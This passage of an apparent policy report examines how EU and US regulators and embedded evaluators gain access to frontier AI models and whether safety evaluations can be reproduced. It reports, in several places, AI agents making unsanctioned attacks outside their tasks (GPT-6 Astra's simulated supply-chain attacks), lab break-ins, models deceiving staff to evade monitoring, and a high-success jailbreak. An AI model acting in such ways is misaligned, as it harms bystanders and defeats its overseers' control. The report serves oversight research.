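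| Logging | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Real-time data sharing | Commission decides the method | Commission decides, but may first invite proposals from the provider |
| Experts' past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Compulsory declaration |
| Provider's view of an expert | No formal right to object | Right to submit reasoned observations |

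Industry gained some procedural rights, while the Commission kept every kind of access it had proposed and closed off several ways of obstructing a test. Civil society got the declarations of interest, but the regulation doesn't set a minimum length for an evaluation or require the Commission to publish a summary of its findings, both of which Uuk had asked for. The Commission could therefore rerun the cyber evaluation and get 60 percent instead of 40 without telling the public.

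### Models outside the Commission's reach

The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It covers an American developer that sells access to its model in France. If that developer keeps its newest model out of the EU, the Commission probably can't order access to that model. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt interpret the Act as also covering models whose outputs people use in the EU, but the clause on model providers mentions only placing models on the market.

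Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act's preamble adds that the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission might therefore have no right to test a powerful model that a company uses for months to write its own software.

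The summer's break-ins turned this into a political dispute. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, warned that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". According to The New Indian Express, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the Act can be enforced from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act's exemption for testing doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. That might help the Commission where a model has attacked real companies, but not where an unreleased model stayed inside its test environment, even if its scores suggested it was very dangerous.

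Foreign law can also obstruct the Commission's access to a model. The EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of US export control orders, and an EU official told reporters that it could happen again. An access decision would legally require a company to give the Commission access to its model, but it couldn't release the company from a conflicting duty under US law.

Providers of models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*. Until then, the Commission can hardly use the compliance ground against them. It could argue that it can already use the systemic-risk ground, which doesn't depend on a breach of duty, but PPC Land describes the enforcement powers as starting only in August 2027 for these models. The transition period will matter less as newer models replace the older ones.

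### The separate rules for AI systems

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, such as a model developer's own chatbot. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that this responsibility is exclusive and also applies when one company built the model and another in the same corporate group built the system. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* adds that the AI Office oversees systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

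The Commission is drafting a separate implementing regulation for these systems. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. The regulation on models has the same periods but lists four such steps. Under the draft, companies could access the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

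The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft's rules on file access and limitation periods. It asks for better protection of third parties that give the Commission information, and for equal treatment of the parties on time limits.

Some evaluations could fall under the rules for both models and AI systems. If a developer tests whether its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, the result depends on the model's training and the chatbot's filters. The access terms in Regulation 2026/1755 apply only to model evaluations, so the AI Office might need to use its powers over AI systems to examine the filters.

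## What US states can demand and inspect

California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish summaries of their safety evaluations. None of the three laws lets officials run their own tests on a model, a power that Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission. California's law is already in force. New York's law and most of Illinois' take effect on 1 January 2027, but Illinois gives developers until 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

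### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) came first, and the other two laws copy most of its wording. All three require a large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it involves outside evaluators. The company must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model.

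The table compares these duties with the EU rules. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
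| Results to publish | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Same as California | Same, in a machine-readable format | None under Articles 53 and 55 |
| Results to send to officials | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 | Signatories of the code of practice: all results relevant to systemic risk |
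| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; the attorney general also gets the audit report | AI Office |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories: only where national security law requires them |
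| How long to keep records | Redacted information: five years | Same as California | Same; full audit report: while the model is deployed, plus five years | Signatories: at least ten years after the model goes on the market |
| Can officials demand more? | Not under this law | Not directly, but the office can write new reporting rules | Only the audit report, with redactions | Yes, under Article 91 |
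| Can officials test the model? | No | No | No | Yes, under Article 92 |

The state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An incident involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons counts if the model provides expert-level assistance, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The invented cyber evaluation, in which the model breaks into computers by itself, would probably be covered. A test of how much the model helps a human hacker who directs every step probably wouldn't be, so the developer could leave the results out of its report.

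None of the laws sets a minimum level of detail for the summaries. Illinois wants them machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims", which should make companies easier to compare. But a machine-readable summary could still contain only a score, such as 40 percent, which nobody could verify without more information.

The five-year retention rule applies only to information that a developer redacts from a published document. If the transparency report listed all 200 tasks and the developer redacted 50 of them, the developer would have to keep those 50. The 1,000 transcripts were never in the report, so leaving them out isn't a redaction. Under these laws, the developer could apparently delete them a week after release.

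The summaries sent to state officials cover models that a company uses internally. Officials may therefore learn something about a powerful model months before its release, when the European Commission may have no right to test it. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule for sending the summaries, while New York and Illinois require officials to agree to the change. The redaction rules apply when a developer "publishes" documents, so they don't clearly extend to these confidential summaries.

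Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 72 hours in New York and Illinois and within 15 days in California. These reports would rarely expose a poor evaluation. Deceiving the developer to get round monitoring counts as an incident only if the model does it outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. So the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July might not qualify, unless the models had also deceived the developers' staff.

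### New York's lost replication clause

New York originally had much stricter record-keeping requirements. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a large developer to record its tests and their results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and to keep this information for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

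In the invented evaluation, the clause would have covered the tasks, the model version, the harness and the limit of 100 commands. A developer that left out the fact that the harness shortened long outputs could have violated the clause. The clause would also have covered many models used only inside the company, because the bill counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment unless it was for purposes such as training or evaluation.

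However, the bill gave third parties no right to see the record. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the developer's safety and security protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required. The protocol had to describe the testing procedure in detail but not the results, which officials would have needed a subpoena to get. Developers had to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible", which gave them an excuse for gaps. The clause's main benefit would have been to preserve evidence for any dispute.

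Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replication clause is a fairly good example. The bill doesn't define "sufficient detail", so a developer could reasonably wonder whether it had to hand over every prompt its engineers had tried.

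Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, replacing the whole article and moving the starting date to 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page dates the original law's entry into force to 19 March, so the replication clause may have been in force for eight days.

The new article has no replication clause. Developers must still describe their risk assessment methods, summarize the results and keep any information they redact. Officials lost the right to request a nearly complete copy of the safety protocol, and the legislature dropped a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original ban on false statements covered only statements and omissions that the developer knew to be false or misleading. The new ban doesn't require knowledge, but it doesn't mention omissions and it exempts reasonable statements made in good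 faith.

New York and California require nearly the same frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject, while California asks how they "approach" it. The difference could help New York's attorney general if a developer published a framework too vague to check.

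### The rules New York could still write

The amended law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office may adopt rules to implement the law and may "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The law's examples include requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office, but the office is not limited to these.

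The office could try to use this power to require item-level results, or even a record that outsiders could replicate. The law's wording supports this, because "additional" requirements must go beyond what the law already contains, and evaluation results clearly bear on safety. But the legislature repealed a replication duty, which strengthens developers' case against such a rule. They could argue that the office can't restore the duty by rule, and cite *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). In that case, New York's highest court struck down a health agency's smoking rules, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the same issue. A narrower rule, such as one requiring the score of every completed run, would probably be easier to defend than a copy of the repealed clause.

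A rule that ordered developers to open their models for testing would have a much weaker legal basis, because the relevant section of the law covers reporting and publication. The office might instead rely on the disclosure statement that large developers must file every two years, which must contain "all the information required by the office". But the law lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a court would probably read the phrase as covering similar information. The developer must name someone to receive official inquiries, but the law doesn't expressly require it to answer them.

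Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. That description fits the rulemaking better than the enforcement, because the office itself can impose penalties only over disclosure statements and the related fees. The attorney general enforces the rest. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services has a much smaller rulemaking power, limited to recognising equivalent federal standards for incident reports. The Illinois law has no general rulemaking section.

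### When a published score becomes a violation

All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model, or about how the developer manages that risk. The ban extends beyond the required documents, so it could cover a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely believed a careless calculation could still break the law.

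Suppose the developer publishes the score of 40 percent and 20 of the 200 tasks later turn out to be faulty. If the staff had checked the tasks with ordinary care and nobody had noticed the faults, the developer's defence would probably succeed. If an engineer had reported the faults a week before publication and her manager had ignored the report, the defence would be much harder to make.

Selective reporting is less clear-cut. If the developer published the 40 percent score but not the runs that scored 47 and 52 percent, the published figure would be true. The developer could argue that the omission was immaterial because all three scores were below its 60 percent threshold. The attorney general could reply that readers would have thought differently about a model 8 points below the threshold than about one 20 points below. The state's argument would be stronger if the developer had described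 40 percent as its best estimate of the model's ability.

A developer can also break the law by failing to follow its own framework. If a developer commits in its framework to improving prompts until scores level off, stopping while scores are still rising is a violation, even if every published number is correct. This may be the most useful provision for checking evaluations, because the attorney general needn't prove that anyone misled the public. But it also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a commitment only to "appropriate elicitation" would be very hard to break.

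### What attorneys general can compel

A state would need internal records to prove any of this, and the frontier laws provide almost no way to get them, so attorneys general would have to rely on older laws. Sections 11180 and 11181 of California's Government Code let heads of state departments, including the attorney general, investigate matters within their jurisdiction, send written questions and issue subpoenas for documents and testimony. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general subpoena evidence about repeated fraud or illegality in business. "Repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person, so a single misleading report might be enough.

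A state investigator can question an engineer under oath, for example about who decided to stop work on the prompts, which the European Commission cannot do under Article 91. The investigator would still need to suspect something that the relevant statute covers, so routine checks of records that look sound would be hard to justify.

Illinois may be able to inspect an AI model itself, as well as documents about it. Section 3 of its Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act lets the attorney general, when investigating a suspected deceptive practice, examine "any merchandise or sample thereof". The Act's definition of merchandise includes services and intangibles. The attorney general could argue that this covers a commercial AI model and that examining a model means running it. The developer could reply that lawmakers had ordinary goods in mind, and that an unreleased copy isn't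 merchandise. The second objection would matter in the invented evaluation, because the developer tested a copy that had no refusal training and was never sold.

Texas gives its attorney general an investigative power written specifically for AI. The Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) describes the state's law, which took effect in January 2026, as prohibiting the development of AI that encourages suicide, violence or crime. Under Section 552.103 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, the attorney general can issue a civil investigative demand after receiving a complaint through an official website. The attorney general can use it to request "any metrics the person uses to evaluate the performance" of the system, its known limitations, a high-level description of safeguards, and other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

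Naming metrics makes it harder for a developer to claim that its scores are irrelevant. In the example, the attorney general could ask for the 40 percent figure and probably the success rate for each kind of task, but would have to request transcripts and harness code under the broader category of necessary documents. But the Texas prohibition on encouraging crime applies to systems built or deployed with that aim, so a complaint that the model is better at hacking than its developer reported probably wouldn't be enough to start an investigation.

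State officials also need no special legal power to test a released model, because they can pay for access like other customers. If the model broke into 70 percent of their practice computers, for example, they would have a good reason to issue a subpoena. But they would be testing the public version, with its refusals and filters, and the developer could close their account.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over AI safety in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The article doesn't describe a dispute over a particular evaluation score.

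### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Federal investigators are using similar powers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks after confirming the investigation, it sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported.

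The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget, citing Axios's source, reports that the FTC also wants some marketing materials and plans to seek testimony from top executives. FTC staff could then compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they knew internally. If a company had advertised a model as unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, staff would have an obvious reason to request the evaluation record. Neither outlet mentions a request for evaluation transcripts or a plan to test a model.

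### Federal attempts to override state laws

The state laws could lose much of their force if Congress passes a federal law that pre-empts, or overrides, them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some federal broadband funding. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the task force began in January 2026 but that the Commerce Department's review of "onerous" state laws had stalled by May.

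In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Under its proposal, states could still enforce general fraud laws and protect consumers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's AI law, which might have provided a test case, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled.

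The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the three frontier laws. The bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally, so these may outlast the frontier laws, and attorneys general could probably still use them to investigate a deceptive safety claim.

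In November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. This version is more likely to advance because Democrats will control both chambers from January, though Trump could veto it. It isn't clear who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". New York's old replication clause could plausibly have qualified, while a summary duty copied from California might add nothing to a federal rule.

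*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December conference. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA wanted one national standard because differing state rules are costly, especially for small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because AI changes too quickly. Schruers' objection is fairly weak for now when applied to evaluation records, because the three laws are nearly identical and their strictest duties don't apply to small firms. It would be stronger if New York's office wrote its own detailed reporting rules.

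SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If such a contract required a developer to keep the results of a joint test secret, the developer could probably leave them out of its California report.

### Objections to compelled speech

Developers could argue that the publication duties violate the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court found that the law probably compelled companies to give opinions on controversial subjects. A frontier AI framework raises a similar problem, because a company must explain what it considers a catastrophic capability and what it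 would do about one.

The states' best answer to a First Amendment objection comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court gave governments more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertising. A test score is much closer to that kind of information than a view about acceptable risk is, so a state could more easily defend requiring a developer to publish "400 successes in 1,000 attempts" than requiring it to explain why 40 percent is safe. But a transparency report isn't an advertisement, and a court might not extend the case to cover one. Subpoenas are less exposed to the objection because they mostly require documents that already exist.

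No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to any of the three frontier laws as of early December 2026.

### Getting a rerun through the courts

Under the three frontier laws, no state official can order a developer to rerun an evaluation. The attorney general can punish a developer for a misleading account of an evaluation, a missing document or a broken framework commitment, but has to prove the violation with evidence gathered some other way. A lawsuit is the most realistic route to a compulsory rerun, apart from the untested argument about merchandise in Illinois.

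California's Code of Civil Procedure lets each side in a civil case inspect, copy, test or sample the other side's documents, property and electronically stored information. If the attorney general sued over the 40 percent score, the state's experts could ask to run the original 200 tasks with the original harness on the copy the developer tested. The developer would probably object that this was costly and endangered its trade secrets. A judge could limit the experts to the developer's computers, or refuse the request if the transcripts were already enough to answer the question. The two sides might also settle on terms that let an independent laboratory repeat the test.

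Either outcome would probably come long after the model's release, and only if the state already had enough evidence to sue. By then the tested copy might be gone, because none of the three laws requires a developer to keep it.

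## Testing by agreement with developers

The UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can't order a developer to hand over a model, so they test unreleased and restricted models by agreement. Such weak powers are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the EU. Outside the EU, none of them legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost no evaluation body in the sample has the power to act on its findings.

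### What the agreements cover

In August 2024 the US body, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on evaluation methods. The UK institute also tests models by arrangement with companies, but the detailed terms don't appear to be public. Most of what outsiders know comes from accounts of particular tests.

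The developer largely decides when testing starts and which copy of the model the testers get. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both institutes among its outside testers. It said that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (copies saved during development) and the final launch candidates. Testers with both kinds of copy can check whether late training changed the results, which the record of the invented cyber evaluation can't show. But they may have little time to do so. METR said it had relatively little time to test o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

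By April 2026 the UK institute had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. It publishes some assessments itself, though it isn't clear whether companies can ask for changes first. In other cases the public depends on the developer's summary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant".

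### How ENISA got access to Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to 12 large US technology companies and about 40 other organisations because it thought the model could make large cyberattacks more likely. The UK institute tested the model and published its assessment within about a week of the announcement. The institute found a significant advance over earlier models, but couldn't say whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

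European agencies had almost no access to Mythos. The Decoder reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI had gained some insight into how Mythos worked from those talks but had not been able to test it. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the code of practice, but the Commission didn't answer when Politico asked whether the office had access.

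The Decoder's explanation is that the EU had no body with the UK institute's technical standing. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, pointed out that Anthropic hadn't released Mythos on the EU market, so the company had no binding obligations for the model there. Both explanations are plausible, but the UK institute had no legal right to the model either, which suggests that technical standing can matter more than legal power.

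After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model in late May, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Meanwhile, the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still didn't know whether they could use Mythos. US export controls explain only part of the delay, because the two sides also spent months after the offer negotiating the type and scope of ENISA's access.

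On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). But Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the Commission's spokesperson said ENISA would not get. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the UK institute hadn't received 5.1 either, so early access to one version apparently doesn't guarantee access to the next.

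Anthropic gave ENISA access to Mythos after negotiation. The Commission did not order it, so ENISA's work was not an evaluation under Article 92, and the rules on access decisions, such as the ban on obstructing a test, didn't apply. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and doesn't enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers, though the AI Office could presumably use a worrying result as a reason to investigate.

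ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that by October ENISA was also testing how well models from the French company Mistral find, fix and exploit security flaws. ENISA doesn't appear to have published results for any of these models. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), ENISA's 2026 assessment rated the EU's cyber threat level without including AI, because ENISA was still studying AI's impact.

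### What government tests have added

In September 2026 the UK institute reported on how GPT-6 Astra behaves when it could attack systems outside its task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested a pre-release copy with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous hacking requests, switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. The environment was simulated, so no real system was at risk.

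The invented cyber evaluation couldn't have produced this finding, because it only counts how often the model finds the password. A model that found the password and also attacked a bystander would get full marks. The 29.2 percent figure is not an estimate of how often the public version, which has its filters on, would do this, or of how often Astra would attack real targets. But the gap between the two models is large, and it would be a good reason to ask OpenAI whether its own tests had found the same change. The institute could hardly have run this test without OpenAI's help, since outsiders can't get a pre-release copy or switch off the company's filters.

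The UK institute's tests have also gone wrong. Schwab and colleagues report that in ten evaluation runs, the institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute published this in July, the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Its account suggests the problem wasn't confined to the two companies' own test environments.

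The most useful US comparison with a developer's published score needed no agreement, because the Chinese company DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the US center reported that DeepSeek V3.1 solved about 55 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, compared with the 66 percent DeepSeek had published. The center's result for OpenAI's GPT-5 was also lower than the developer's, at 63 percent compared with roughly 75 percent. Since the two gaps were similar, the most likely explanation is that the models performed worse in the center's harness than in the companies' own, rather than that DeepSeek inflated its score.

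The center's safety tests probably added more. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models in the comparison.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on 12 September. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

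The main argument for embedding evaluators at AI developers is that outsiders otherwise see a model too late. Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company's monitoring and internal rules also affect the risk, and testers can't examine those by prompting a finished model.

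Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

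On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more open during the talks. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks, has narrower access and still needs approval to publish.

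OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares its role to contract work. Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, have published more of their terms:

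| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to | A handful of models and selected evaluations; OpenAI decides on further requests |
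| Limits on publication | Narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on models used only internally |

Transluce's pilot comes closest to checking a developer's evaluation record. Its staff will see many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. In the invented cyber evaluation, they might therefore find the two unreported runs that scored 47 and 52 percent. They could then tell the public that the record was incomplete, but OpenAI could ask them to redact the scores. If the tested copy counted as an internal-only model, they couldn't publish the results at all. The full report would still go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

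Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint about the whole programme. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she objects that no assessor can read the company's internal chat to see what employees discuss. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to plan a fuller assessment for early 2027, but under the present terms Altman hasn't kept his promise.

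### Access that depends on consent

Developers can agree to outside testing of models that regulators may have no right to test. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to the reasoning those models write out before answering, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it stated.

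Cooperation can also improve what a developer tells the public. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, published its own assessment, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A regulator might need months of formal correspondence to get the same result.

The developer can refuse, delay or narrow access, and the evaluator has no legal remedy. ENISA waited more than three months after Anthropic's offer and still didn't get the newest version. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism, which outsiders would struggle to detect. Even with generous access, a small team may not have enough time to use it well. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that METR's six people will spend most of their time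 keeping up with the volume of material. The group that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, an engineer who knows about an unreported test run now has more reason to keep quiet.

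Compulsory powers could make voluntary access easier to get. ENISA had access to Mythos 5 within six weeks of the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers taking effect. The timing may be a coincidence, since the US had also eased its restrictions, but a company that expects an order has less to gain from refusing access. Bodies without such powers could at least copy Transluce, which will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A developer that refused would then lose some public trust, and readers would know which questions the testers couldn't answer.

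## Reproducing an evaluation from its documentation alone

A competent outside team usually can't repeat a frontier developer's safety test from the published record alone. The record tends to leave out settings that change the score, and some tests depend on secret questions or particular people. The team may still be able to confirm the developer's conclusion without matching its score.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for what these records should contain. It has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test chemical and biological abilities. A developer's report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting its minimum. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a report on a badly designed test could get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues also caution that even a very detailed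 report may not let outsiders replicate every result, because developers may use private models, harnesses or tests.

### The model and the tasks

A product name isn't enough to repeat a test, because it can refer to many versions of a model, with and without safeguards. STREAM asks developers to label the versions they tested and, if they didn't test the released version, to estimate how its abilities differ from those of the tested ones. If the record of the hypothetical cyber evaluation gave only the product name, the outside team would test the released model, which refuses some requests, instead of the version that scored 40 percent.

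The team also needs the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. Suppose the developer's prompt told the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. Without that sentence, even the right copy of the model might refuse to continue.

A test's name, like a model's, can be ambiguous. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio, asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. In one version the model picks a single correct answer, and in a harder version it must find all the correct ones. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59 percent on an early form of the easier version. When SecureBio tested them on the harder one, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. A team that ran the harder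 version by mistake would therefore get a score at least 15 points below the original. Readers of OpenAI's report could also have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than the older o1.

A developer that used only some of a benchmark's tasks should explain in the record how it chose them. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposed reporting standard, adds the languages tested and whether the model worked with images or only with text.

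### The harness, the tools and the budget

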